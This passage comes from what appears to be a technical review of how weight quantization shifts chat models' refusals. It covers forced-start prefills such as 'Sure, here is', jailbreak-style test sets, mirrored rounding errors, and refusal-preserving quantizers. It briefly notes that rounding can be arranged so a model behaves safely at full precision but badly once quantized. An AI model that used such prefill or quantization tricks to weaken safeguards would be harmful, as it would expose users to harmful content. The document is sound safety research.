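No rate moves by more than 0.8 points, and over-refusal doesn't increase. The 8-bit build changed its refusal rate more than the 4-bit one did, but the differences are too small to show which build affects refusal more. The stability is unlikely to be due to size alone, because Reflection carefully chose which parts of the 4-bit build to round. It rounded only the *experts*, blocks of weights that Beam uses only a few of for each token. Attention and several other parts stay at 16 bits, but the experts hold most of the weights, so the file still averages about 4.7 bits per weight.

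The engineers chose the scales for the 4-bit weights by their effect on each layer's output, and compared four recipes by KL divergence from the original model. The chosen recipe had a divergence of 0.0290, against 0.0315 for the simplest. Ordinary benchmark scores were too noisy to rank the recipes. Reflection reports refusal rates only for the released builds, so the comparison doesn't show whether lower divergence preserves refusals.

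The 4-bit build can keep a stable refusal rate and still write different replies. On long software tasks, its top-ranked next token matched the original's 96.8% of the time. If the same rate held for refusals and mismatches were independent, nearly half of refusals would differ from the original's somewhere in the first 20 tokens. Most of these differences would only change the wording, but some could be flips between refusing and complying that cancel out in Reflection's averages.

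## Errors of equal size but different pattern in three chat models

Audits that compare quantization formats change the amount and pattern of rounding noise at once, and sometimes the serving program too. Kaya changed only the pattern, in two small chat models whose refusals had shifted at 4 bits. Reversing the sign of every rounding error leaves the SQNR unchanged, but it reversed the estimated shift in refusals. This is the most direct evidence so far that builds with equal SQNR can behave differently.

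### Measuring a shift

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and made every quantized build from the original 16-bit weights. Kaya ran most of the builds and the original models in mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers, with the same chat template. The default 4-bit build uses round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, though in a private code repository rather than a public registry.

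In the *free start*, the model receives one of 400 WildJailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, and writes the whole reply itself. In the *forced start*, it receives one of 562 direct harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to test whether it continues to comply. A judge model labels the replies. Both versions of a model get the same prompts, and the significance test uses only the prompts where their labels differ. If quantization has no net effect, about half of those differences should be in each direction.

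The 8-bit builds give a baseline for how many labels change when quantization has no important effect on the model. Their perplexity was practically the same as the original models', but only 7% to 35% of their forced-start replies matched the originals' token for token. The judged label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The net shifts were at most 1.2 points in either direction, and none was significant.

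At 4 bits, churn was 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% in the three models. A 4-bit grid has 15 steps and an 8-bit grid has 255, so 4-bit errors are 17 times larger and SQNR is about 24.6 dB lower. Yet churn was only about double its 8-bit level or a little more, because even a tiny error can change an early token. Two randomly sampled runs of the same original weights disagreed at similar rates, on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama. Churn of 18% is therefore not a sign of damage unless the changes tend in one direction.

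### Two shifts in opposite directions

The table gives the change from the original to the default 4-bit build, in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful replies, forced start | Harmful replies, free start | Refusals of harmless requests in jailbreak style | Refusals of plain harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 | −0.4 |
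| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 | +1.2 |

With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of prompts before quantization and 24.2% after, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Labels changed on 101 prompts, 68 towards harm and 33 away.

Kaya also labelled some of these replies by hand, without knowing which build had written them, and estimated a shift of +19.4 points. This is convincing evidence of the shift's direction but not its size. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two replies different labels. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of these and only the original reply in 9, a net 25 prompts, or 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from 50 randomly chosen pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. Twenty-five of those pairs represent the 393 prompts where the judge found no harm in either reply,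 so each counts for 2.8 points, and a net five of them would add 14. The interval for the human estimate is therefore wide, from 6.0 to 33.4 points.

With a free start, Llama complied with 45.0% of the disguised harmful requests before quantization and 34.8% after. Labels changed on 67 prompts, 54 towards refusal and 13 towards compliance. Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, 15.2% after quantization compared with 9.5% before, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.017. Llama's refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests barely changed.

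With a forced start, Llama's labels changed on 104 of the 562 prompts, 52 in each direction. The weights and their rounding errors were the same with a free start, and churn was similar (16.8%, compared with 18.5% for the forced start), but only the free start produced a net shift. When Kaya forced replies to the disguised requests to begin "Sure, here is", Llama's shift on those requests also disappeared. The rounding error seems to affect how Llama opens a reply, which is where standard safety training has most of its effect.

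Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either main test, though it may have moved slightly towards compliance. After quantization, it refused 12.4% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, down from 21.0%, and complied 3.8 points more often (interval 1.8 to 6.0) on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. These results were exploratory or secondary. Free-start results in general also call for caution, because the estimated shifts were larger on the 200 earlier prompts that Kaya used to decide what to test. On those prompts, Qwen3-4B had shifted by +10.0 points and Llama by −14.5, and both estimates shrank on the new prompts.

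### Rearranging the rounding error

A 4-bit build is one of many possible changes to the weights of the same size. Perhaps Llama refuses more after any such change, in which case the direction of the shift would be a property of Llama, and SQNR might be enough to predict the result once an engineer knew the model. To test this, Kaya took each weight matrix **W** and its rounding error **E**, and built 16-bit models with other errors of the same size:

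- a *mirror* build, **W** − **E**, with the sign of every error reversed
- three *shuffled* builds, with the errors rearranged within each group of 64 weights
- three *Gaussian* builds, with the errors replaced by bell-curve noise that has the same power in each row of the matrix

All of these have the same weight SQNR as the 4-bit build. To check the method, Kaya also added the real error **E** to the 16-bit weights, which reproduced the shifts at +4.8 and −10.7 points.

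| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

In both models, the mirror's estimate has the opposite sign to the real build's. Neither mirror result is significant alone, since the intervals run from −6.0 to 0.0 for Qwen2.5-3B and from −0.2 to +7.8 for Llama. But each mirror differs clearly from its real build, by 9.2 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 14.0 in Llama. The two builds in each pair have identical SQNR, so these differences are stronger evidence than the mirror results alone.

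The six random builds average +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama, so neither model reliably shifts in one direction when its weights change by this amount. *QuantiBias* treats rounding error as meaningless noise, and on average these controls behave that way. But a developer releases only one build, and the shifts from individual random builds have a standard deviation of about 2 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 5 in Llama, where they range from −7.3 to +6.5.

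Llama's real shift is thus less than two standard deviations from the random average. Kaya reports a difference of −9.1 points between the real shift and that average, with an interval of −12.3 to −5.9, but the interval comes from resampling the prompts and doesn't include the variation between random builds. With only six random builds, it is hard to estimate how often a random error of this size would move Llama by 10 points. The experiment shows that the direction of a shift depends on the pattern of the error, but not that real rounding is unusually harmful compared with random errors.

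Llama's shuffled builds also average −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while its Gaussian builds average +2.5. Unlike Gaussian noise, shuffling keeps the exact error values in each group, so something about those values may push Llama towards refusal regardless of their position. Three builds of each kind are too few to tell.

### Why the sign matters

The mirror result can be explained by assuming that a small error **E** changes a model's compliance rate by L + Q, where L is proportional to the error and Q to its square. Reversing every sign in **E** changes L to −L but leaves Q the same. Half the difference between the changes under the real and mirrored errors therefore estimates L, and half their sum estimates Q.

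For Qwen2.5-3B, L is +4.6 points and Q is +1.6. For Llama, L is −7.0 and Q is −3.3, with an interval for Q of −6.6 to 0.0. So most of each shift comes from L, the term that depends on sign, but up to a third of Llama's shift may come from Q.

SQNR depends only on squared values, so it is the same for **E** and −**E**. For an input **x**, the error in a layer's output is **Ex** in the real build and −**Ex** in the mirror. On every prompt, this error has the same power in both builds along every direction, including the refusal direction. Later layers receive different inputs in the two builds, so the accumulated errors diverge, but no squared error measured within one layer could show which build will refuse more.

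Perplexity should behave differently, because its linear term vanishes at a minimum. In Qwen2.5-3B the real and mirror errors raised perplexity by nearly the same amount, 15% and 14%, though in Llama the figures were 4% and 6%. (Kaya measured likelihood on the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts, which converts to these percentages.)

Even for an ordinary loss, the effect of rounding depends on whether the errors in different weights have the same or opposite signs. *Up or Down?* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which errors Δ₁ and Δ₂ in two weights raise the loss in proportion to Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₁Δ₂. Suppose that rounding both weights to the nearest level gives errors of +0.4 steps each. The loss then rises by 0.48 units. Rounding the second weight the other way changes its error to −0.6, and the loss rises by only 0.28 units. The network performs better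 even though the noise power has grown from 0.32 to 0.52, which lowers the SQNR by 2.1 dB.

Nagel and colleagues found the same thing in a real image classifier, ResNet18. They rounded its first layer to 4 bits in 100 random ways, with each weight more likely to go to the closer level. A weight that lies a fraction p of the way between two levels then has an average squared error of p(1 − p)Δ². Averaged over all p, this is Δ²/6, twice the noise power of nearest rounding, so the SQNR is about 3 dB lower. Yet 48 of the 100 versions were more accurate than nearest rounding, which scored 52.29%, and the best reached 63.06%. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, gave 0.10% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. They used this finding to develop AdaRound, which rounds each weight up or down to reduce the error in the layer's output.

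People can also exploit this freedom deliberately and arrange the rounding so that a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

### Half and double the error

SQNR is more useful when the pattern of the error stays the same. Kaya halved and doubled the real error, which raises and lowers the SQNR by 6.02 dB, the same change as adding or removing one bit.

| Size of the error | SQNR, relative to the 4-bit build | Qwen2.5-3B: shift | Qwen2.5-3B: rise in perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: shift | Llama-3.2-3B: rise in perplexity |
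|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6.02 dB higher | +2.7 | 3% | −5.8 | 0.5% |
| Real | equal | +6.2 | 15% | −10.3 | 4% |
| Double | 6.02 dB lower | +10.7 | 135% | −17.8 | 25% |

Each doubling of the error multiplied the shift by between 1.7 and 2.3 and the rise in perplexity by more than four, as the expansion predicts. Perplexity therefore recovers faster than refusals do as errors get smaller. With half the error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, a significant change, but its perplexity had risen by only half a percent, and hardly any engineer would reject a build for a rise that small.

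If the shift kept shrinking in proportion to the errors, Llama would shift by about 0.6 points at 8 bits, where its errors are 17 times smaller than at 4 bits. The measured shift was also small, at −1.3 points, with an interval of −3.8 to +1.0. But moving to 8 bits also changes the pattern of errors, because each weight falls at a different place between two levels, so the remaining shift could go in either direction. The half-error and double-error models help show the effect of error size, but no real quantizer produces them.

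### SQNR and perplexity across real builds

Kaya reports the size of the weight errors relative to the weights for several real builds, which allows a small comparison of SQNR with changes in refusal. The median relative error in Qwen2.5-3B's default 4-bit build is 0.094, or an SQNR of 20.5 dB. The noise formula gives nearly the same figure: 64 values drawn from a bell curve typically span about 4.7 standard deviations, so 15 steps give 12 × 15² / 4.7² = 122, or 20.9 dB.

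| Build | Bits per weight | Weight SQNR | Rise in perplexity | Shift in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (forced start), default 4-bit | 4.50 | 20.5 dB | 15% | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, groups of 32 | 5.00 | not reported | 11% | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mix of 4 and 6 bits | 4.77 | not reported | 12% | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ | 4.50 | not comparable | 8% | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | 4.25 | 18.6 dB | 30% | −0.7 |
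| Llama-3.2-3B (free start), default 4-bit | 4.50 | 20.6 dB | 4% | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 4.50 | not comparable | 3% | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 4.50 | 19.1 dB | 4% | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4 | 4.25 | 18.6 dB | 7% | −16.0 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 has the lowest weight SQNR and the highest perplexity, yet it is the only build in the table whose refusals did not shift. In Llama, MXFP4 has the largest shift, as its SQNR would suggest, but GPTQ has a lower SQNR than the default build and about half the shift. Two models and five SQNR values are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out. GPTQ is designed to reduce error in the layer's output, so output SQNR might have ranked it differently. But an engineer who had used weight SQNR or perplexity to choose between the default build and MXFP4 for Qwen2.5-3B would have picked the default build, whose refusals shifted.

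Perplexity is no better than SQNR at predicting which model's behaviour changes most. At 4 bits, Llama lost the least likelihood of the three models but had the largest shift in the free start.

MXFP4, the noisiest build, did change a behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B that was not under test. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, the model failed to stop and wrote an invented message from the user. Kaya saw this in no other build. The fault remained when the same weights ran in 16-bit arithmetic, so it came from the rounding and not from the software.

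The llama.cpp Q4_K_M builds, at 5.00 bits per weight for these models, moved Qwen2.5-3B by −1.2 points and Llama by +2.5, neither significantly. The build with groups of 32 uses the same number of bits but did shift Qwen2.5-3B. Q4_K_M still changed 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5% of Llama's, but the changes nearly cancelled out.

In Llama and Qwen2.5-3B, the similarity between two builds' errors did not reliably predict whether the builds shifted together. Kaya measured this similarity with the cosine between the error patterns, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama, GPTQ's error has a cosine of 0.32 with the default build's and MXFP4's has 0.07, but MXFP4 produced the larger shift in the same direction. For Qwen2.5-3B, AWQ's error has a cosine of 0.04 with the default build's, but AWQ produced nearly the same shift. The cosine is an average over billions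 of weights, so it may miss the few that matter to refusals, just as SQNR does.

### A measure that keeps the sign

Squared measures don't record which way an error points, so Kaya measured how far, and which way, each build moved the model's internal state along the refusal direction just before the model began to write. A move down this direction should mean more compliance, and a move up should mean more refusal.

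In the default 4-bit builds, the state moved as expected, falling by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B under the forced start and rising by 0.13 in Llama in the free start. It moved the other way in the mirror builds of both models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the movement also grew with the size of the error, from −0.36 at half size to −2.16 at double size.

How far a build moved the state still didn't identify which builds would change behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B, a Gaussian build moved the state by −0.66 and MXFP4 moved it by −0.61, nearly as far as the default build, but neither became more compliant. The default build moved it furthest in the free start (−1.42), where its behaviour didn't change significantly. The correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44 across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, which was not significant, and −0.54 across 14 builds of Llama, which was just significant (p = 0.047). However, the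 Llama build with the largest shift towards refusal, the double-error build, moved the state in the opposite direction to the one expected.

The measurement averaged over prompts at a single point in the reply. A build could lower this average by moving prompts far from the boundary, which would change no decisions. A better test would combine the signed movement on each prompt with that prompt's margin, but Kaya didn't try this.

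### AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model

Kadadekar also tested Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ and GPTQ, and refusals of harmful requests fell by 22.7 and 20.9 points, respectively. In Kaya's free-start test, AWQ changed compliance by +1.0 point, with an interval of −3.0 to +4.8, and GPTQ made the model 5.2 points less compliant. The results differ in size for both methods and in direction for GPTQ.

Kadadekar used direct requests and Kaya used disguised ones, and a build could easily lose refusals on one set but not the other. Kaya didn't test AWQ or GPTQ on direct requests without a forced opening, but did test the default 4-bit build on them, and Llama's compliance fell from 6.4% to 4.4%. With MXFP4 it fell to 1.4%. Ordinary 4-bit rounding therefore doesn't generally make this model comply with direct harmful requests, though the AWQ and GPTQ errors in Kadadekar's builds had their own patterns.

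Kadadekar's losses may also be partly due to a change of program and chat template. Kaya kept both the same for these builds and the original, so Kaya's comparison is a more trustworthy measure of the effect of rounding.

Quantization software can also fail. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity more than 10,000 times the original's, and raising some layers to 6 bits didn't help, so Kaya excluded it. Any quality check would catch such a failure, but it can't explain Kadadekar's result, because those Llama builds still produced good text.

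### Artificial noise in other models

Kaya took the idea of matched errors from *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* by Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), who used it to study ability. They rounded the weights and activations of four models to 8 bits, then replaced the rounding errors with artificial ones of the same total power in each matrix. They tested how well the models predicted the last word of a passage.

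The artificial errors did about as much damage as real rounding in two BLOOM models and much more in two LLaMA models. The damage depended mainly on which values received more noise. Whether the noise had a bell-curve distribution, a uniform distribution or a fixed size with random signs made little difference. At the same SQNR, noise in proportion to each value did the least damage in all four models, and noise that was larger for small values almost destroyed their performance.

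Gong and colleagues then built a quantizer that rounds the cube root of each value, so its levels are close together near zero and further apart for large values. With 8-bit weights and activations, it raised the accuracy of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model from 0.8% to 82.5%, compared with 83.0% for the original. Floating-point formats space their levels similarly.

Most noise experiments on safety don't match the noise to a quantizer's error. Kaya cites two such experiments, with different results. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) reports that noise in the activations weakens refusals. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that random changes to the weights below a certain size leave average safety intact.

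Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared random noise with real quantization in *Aligned but Fragile*. Quantizing Llama-3-8B's weights and activations to 4 bits raised perplexity from 8.3 to 13.9 and the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench by 15.0 points. Random weight noise that raised perplexity to the same 13.9 increased the success rate by only 5.0 points. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the error's pattern from that of its size, because the noise affected only the weights and its power didn't match that of the quantization error.

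Their tests with activation noise come closer to showing how refusals vary with signal-to-noise ratio. They set the noise as a fraction of the activations' standard deviation, so a fraction of 0.1 gives a ratio of about 20 dB where the noise enters.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Harmful requests that succeed, Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests that succeed, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 10.7% | 29.7% |
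| 26 dB | 14.2% | 30.2% |
| 22 dB | 20.3% | not tested |
| 20 dB | 25.7% | 30.4% |
| 18 dB | 23.3% | not tested |
| 16 dB | not tested | 33.9% |

Llama-3-8B gave more harmful replies as noise increased, down to an SQNR of 20 dB. At 18 dB, the HarmBench classifier found slightly fewer harmful replies, while Llama Guard found far more in the same set. At 20 dB, the rate of harmful replies had risen by 15 points in Llama-3-8B but by less than one point in Qwen2-7B, so a threshold taken from one model would have been badly wrong for the other. Perplexity was some indication of this difference, since at 20 dB it had nearly doubled in Llama-3-8B and risen by 15% in Qwen2-7B.

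Real 4-bit weights, with activations left at 16 bits, also affected the two models differently. The success rate rose by 10.3 points in Llama-3-8B and fell by 2.0 points in Qwen2-7B. Rounding Qwen2-7B's activations to 4 bits as well broke the model, raising its perplexity above 3,000, and the judges' results diverged widely. The HarmBench classifier counted none of its replies as harmful, Llama Guard counted 72%, and a check for refusal phrases counted all of them.

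## Quantizers designed to preserve refusal

Researchers can also test the SQNR rule by designing a quantizer to preserve something other than the average accuracy of a model's numbers. If the new objective improves refusals at the same number of bits without lowering the average error, then average error can't have determined the refusals. The test is weaker if the method stores some weights at more bits, since that also lowers the average error. It fails if the method retrains the model, since training can restore refusals whatever the rounding does.

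*Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) steers the rounding towards the chat model and away from the base model it was trained from. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) either retrains the quantized model or keeps some of its weights at 16 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues also keep selected weights at 16 bits. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair a model after fine-tuning has weakened its refusals.

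| Method | Keeps weights at 16 bits | Uses harmful prompts | Retrains the model | Average error and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wee and colleagues | no | no | no | reports both |
| Chen and colleagues (Q-resafe) | in one version | in some tests | in the other version | reports neither |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | yes | yes | no | reports neither |
| Tan and colleagues | no | yes | no, but tunes the quantizer | reports neither |

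Only the experiment by Wee and colleagues gives real evidence against using average error as an objective, and that evidence comes from a multiple-choice safety test, not from refusals. None of the four studies measured over-refusal.

### What standard quantizers minimize

Let **W** be a layer's weights, **E** their rounding errors and **x**ₜ the activations for token t in a sample text of n tokens. The error in the layer's output for that token is **Ex**ₜ, and its average power is

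average error = (1/n) Σ |**Ex**ₜ|²

GPTQ is designed to minimize the average error in a layer's output on sample text. Because the power of the correct output doesn't depend on the rounding, minimizing this error is the same as maximizing the layer's output SQNR on that text. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) shows that AWQ's objective is a simpler version of the same average that ignores correlations between channels.

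Every token counts equally in this average, although an error on one token may do much more harm than the same error on another. Xu therefore weights the tokens. Let **g**ₜ be the gradient of the prediction loss for token t, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the layer's output changes. The rounding error changes that token's loss by about **g**ₜ · **Ex**ₜ. In a trained model, these changes largely cancel out over many tokens, so Xu squares them before averaging. If the gradients point in no particular direction, the result is

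expected rise in loss ≈ (1/2dn) Σ |**g**ₜ|² |**Ex**ₜ|²

where d is the number of values in the output for each token.

For example, suppose one token has a squared gradient of 9 and another has a squared gradient of 1. One way of rounding leaves squared errors of 1 and 5 on these tokens, and a second leaves 2 and 2. The second has the smaller total error (4 against 6) and therefore the higher SQNR. But its weighted error is larger (20 against 14), so it should do more harm.

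In simulations where gradients varied widely between tokens, adding the weights to GPTQ reduced the rise in prediction loss by a factor of 3.2 at 4 bits and 2.8 at 3 bits. The simulations didn't test safety. To protect refusals, an engineer could instead use the gradient of the refusal margin on harmful requests. The squared term (**g**ₜ · **Ex**ₜ)² would then measure only the part of the error that moves the margin, so it would be more targeted than SQNR.

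Like SQNR, though, this measure would give Kaya's real and mirrored rounding errors the same score within a single layer. The unsquared sum of **g**ₜ · **Ex**ₜ would distinguish them, but none of the four methods uses it.

### Steering away from the base model

Wee and colleagues' method builds on OSTQuant, a quantizer that learns how to rotate and scale weights and activations before rounding them. Without rounding, these transformations leave the model's output unchanged, so training them can affect behaviour only by changing the rounding errors. This makes the method well suited to testing SQNR. As with per-channel scales in the key-value cache, the number of bits for each value stays the same.

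The training uses 128 samples of encyclopedia text and compares the next-token probabilities of the quantized model, the chat model and the base model. The loss has two parts:

- **Pull:** the KL divergence from the chat model to the quantized model, over the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely.
- **Push:** the KL divergence from the base model to the quantized model, over the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most.

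The method minimizes the pull minus 0.75 times the push. The idea is that safety training accounts for some of the difference between the chat and base models, so moving the quantized model away from the base model should protect the effects of that training.

This loss can reward a quantized model for overshooting the chat model. Suppose a reply can start only with "I" or "Sure", and the chat model gives "Sure" a probability of 10% while the base model gives it 70%. A quantized model that matches the chat model exactly has a loss of −0.77, while one that gives "Sure" only 5% has a better loss of −1.11. Wee and colleagues state that an exact match is optimal when the push has a weight of 1 and covers all tokens, but the same example contradicts this. When they tried this version, perplexity rose to 69,031. Restricting the push to 500 tokens kept perplexity at 8.43. The loss can still reward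 overshooting, though, so a test of over-refusal would have been especially useful.

The main evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B at W4A4. Wee and colleagues trained the same transformations with four different objectives and measured each resulting model's squared output error and its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test.

| Objective | Squared error | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
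| Squared error | 0.4374 | 8.37 | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| KL divergence, all tokens | 0.4489 | 8.28 | 62.3% | 58.0% |
| KL divergence, top tokens (pull only) | 0.4568 | 8.29 | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Pull and push | 0.4564 | 8.41 | 62.7% | 60.1% |
| Original, 16 bits | none | 7.23 | 68.3% | 62.6% |

Adding the push changed the squared error by less than 0.01 dB but raised the SafetyBench score by 2.6 points. The pull-and-push build had 4% more squared error than the build trained to minimize it, or about 0.2 dB less SQNR, but scored 2.9 points higher. An engineer choosing by squared error or perplexity would have rejected the build with the best safety score.

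Adding the push probably gains less than 2.6 points, because the table shows only the best of the ten combinations of push strength and number of tokens that Wee and colleagues tried. Scores ranged from 57.0% to 60.1%. With 500 tokens, the average over five push strengths was 58.9%, 1.4 points above the pull-only build. Gains over ordinary OSTQuant were also small in other models, at 0.8 points in Llama-2-7B, 0.7 in Mistral-7B and less than one point in Llama-2-13B and Qwen2-7B.

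The breakdown by topic doesn't fit the explanation well either. Wee and colleagues say the method helps most in areas that safety training targets directly, such as offensiveness and illegal activities. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for those two areas rose by 1.2 and 2.8 points, while the score for privacy and property rose by 8.4 points, to slightly above the original model's. The base model also scored higher than the chat model on offensiveness (69.4% against 56.8%), so moving away from the base model may not help there.

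SafetyBench is also a poor substitute for a refusal test, because Llama's score stayed the same when Kharinaev and colleagues removed the model's refusal direction. Wee and colleagues tested harmful AdvBench requests on Qwen2-7B and report that their build resisted them best, but they give no squared error for that model. Their experiment shows that builds with equal average error can differ in safety knowledge, but not whether they can differ in refusals.

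### Retraining after quantization

The main version of Q-resafe repairs a model after quantization. Chen and colleagues give the original and quantized models the same prompts, then label the original's replies as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected. They train the quantized model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. To avoid harming the model's general ability, they update only the 60% of weights with the highest importance scores (the size of the weight times its gradient). They round the updates so the model stays at low precision.

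The table gives the share of harmful AdvBench requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered. The original model answered 0.3%. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA all involved training on sample data, in this case harmless conversations.

| Bits | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | AWQ | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 17.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 29.5% | 5.9% |
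| 2 | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 38.6% | 12.4% |

Within each method, models gave more harmful answers at fewer bits, as the SQNR rule predicts. But the three methods that train the model had already lost 15 to 41 points at 8 bits. They lost less than 2 more points going from 8 bits to 4, which should lower the SQNR by about 24 dB. Training is more likely than rounding to have caused most of this damage. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues trained the 16-bit model, without any quantization, on just ten harmful examples, and it answered 50.0% of harmful requests.

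Training also explains why the repair worked. Ordinary DPO on all the weights lowered the rate of harmful answers to 1.5% for LLM-QAT and 2.4% for QLoRA, while Q-resafe, which updates only selected weights, reached 1.6% and 2.4%. Selecting weights cut the time for LLM-QAT from 9.6 GPU hours to 1.2 but did not make the repair more effective. The repaired 4-bit model also scored higher than the original on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality (7.14 against 6.65), so the training did more than reverse the effects of rounding. The results therefore provide little evidence about which rounding errors harm refusals.

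The other version of Q-resafe involves no retraining. It keeps the weights with the highest importance scores at 16 bits and rounds the others. Chen and colleagues tested it with an attack that samples replies at different settings until the model gives a harmful one. At one of these settings, the original Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 25.1% of requests, the 4-bit AWQ build to 42.4% and the Q-resafe build to 25.0%. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 10.4%, 17.9% and 11.1%. (The paper also compares the 42.4% with the original's 0.3%, but that figure comes from a test without the attack.)

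If Q-resafe protected its default 60% of weights here, the "4-bit" build averages 11.2 bits per weight. Rounding noise then affects only the other 40%, so the weight SQNR rises by about 4 dB even if the protected weights are no more important than the rest. Average error and refusals should both improve, so comparing this build with 4-bit AWQ doesn't test the rule.

The mixed build gave harmful answers to 25.0% of requests and the 8-bit AWQ build to 39.1%, even though the mixed build's weight SQNR should be about 20 dB lower. This would be strong evidence against average error as a predictor if rounding alone explained the results. But a 14-point loss from 8-bit rounding is far larger than other audits have found, so something else may have affected the AWQ builds.

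### Protecting the weights that matter for safety

Al Hakim and colleagues score the sensitivity of individual weights. Each weight's score is the average squared gradient of the loss on 128 AdvBench examples minus the same quantity for ordinary instructions, so a high score means the weight matters more for safety than for general ability. They add a similar score for social bias, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The method needs harmful examples but no retraining, and again averages 11.2 bits per weight.

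The table gives the share of safe replies to harmful requests from MultiJail.

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |

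The protected Llama scored 51 points higher in Korean than the unquantized version, although protecting weights should bring a build closer to the original model. Much of this gain can't be due to better refusals. The original gave unsafe replies to 26.3% of the Korean requests and invalid ones, such as nonsense, to 58.1%. Even if every unsafe reply had become safe, about 25 points of the gain would have to come from replies that used to be invalid. Rounding 40% of the weights is unlikely to improve a model's Korean, so the builds may have differed in some other way.

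In English, the changes were modest. On the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, attacks succeeded 29 times against the original Llama, 27 times against AWQ and 22 times against the build that protects 60% of the weights. Attacks succeeded 21 times with 40% of the weights protected and 20 times with 20% protected. Going from 60% to 20% protected doubles the share of rounded weights, which lowers the weight SQNR by about 3 dB, yet the model became no easier to attack. This is weak evidence against average error as a predictor of safety changes, because the results differ by only a few prompts.

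Al Hakim and colleagues also compared their scores with Q-resafe's importance scores, protecting the same share of weights with each so that the average number of bits was equal. Their scores did better on HEx-PHI at all three shares, but Q-resafe's did better on Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. A control build with 60% of its weights protected at random would have shown how much of the benefit comes from having more bits.

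They ran a related control for social bias, protecting the weights in Gemma-7B that mattered for general ability but not for bias. This build should have had less rounding noise than plain AWQ, but it preferred stereotypes slightly more often (51.6% of cases against 50.5%, where 50% is neutral). This is the right kind of test, but with about 2,100 items, a difference this small could easily be chance. They didn't run the same control for refusals.

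### Adding error on purpose

Tan and colleagues show that a quantizer can increase refusals by deliberately changing the model's activations. They start with a chat model that refuses less often after fine-tuning, so their study doesn't measure the damage that quantization does.

For each layer, the method fits a linear boundary between the original chat model's activations on harmless prompts and on harmful ones. It then quantizes the fine-tuned model, using 50 harmless and 150 harmful prompts to adjust the scales and clipping limits. On harmless prompts, the objective is the usual one of keeping the output close to the unrounded model's. On harmful prompts, the objective instead pushes the activations further onto the harmful side of the boundary.

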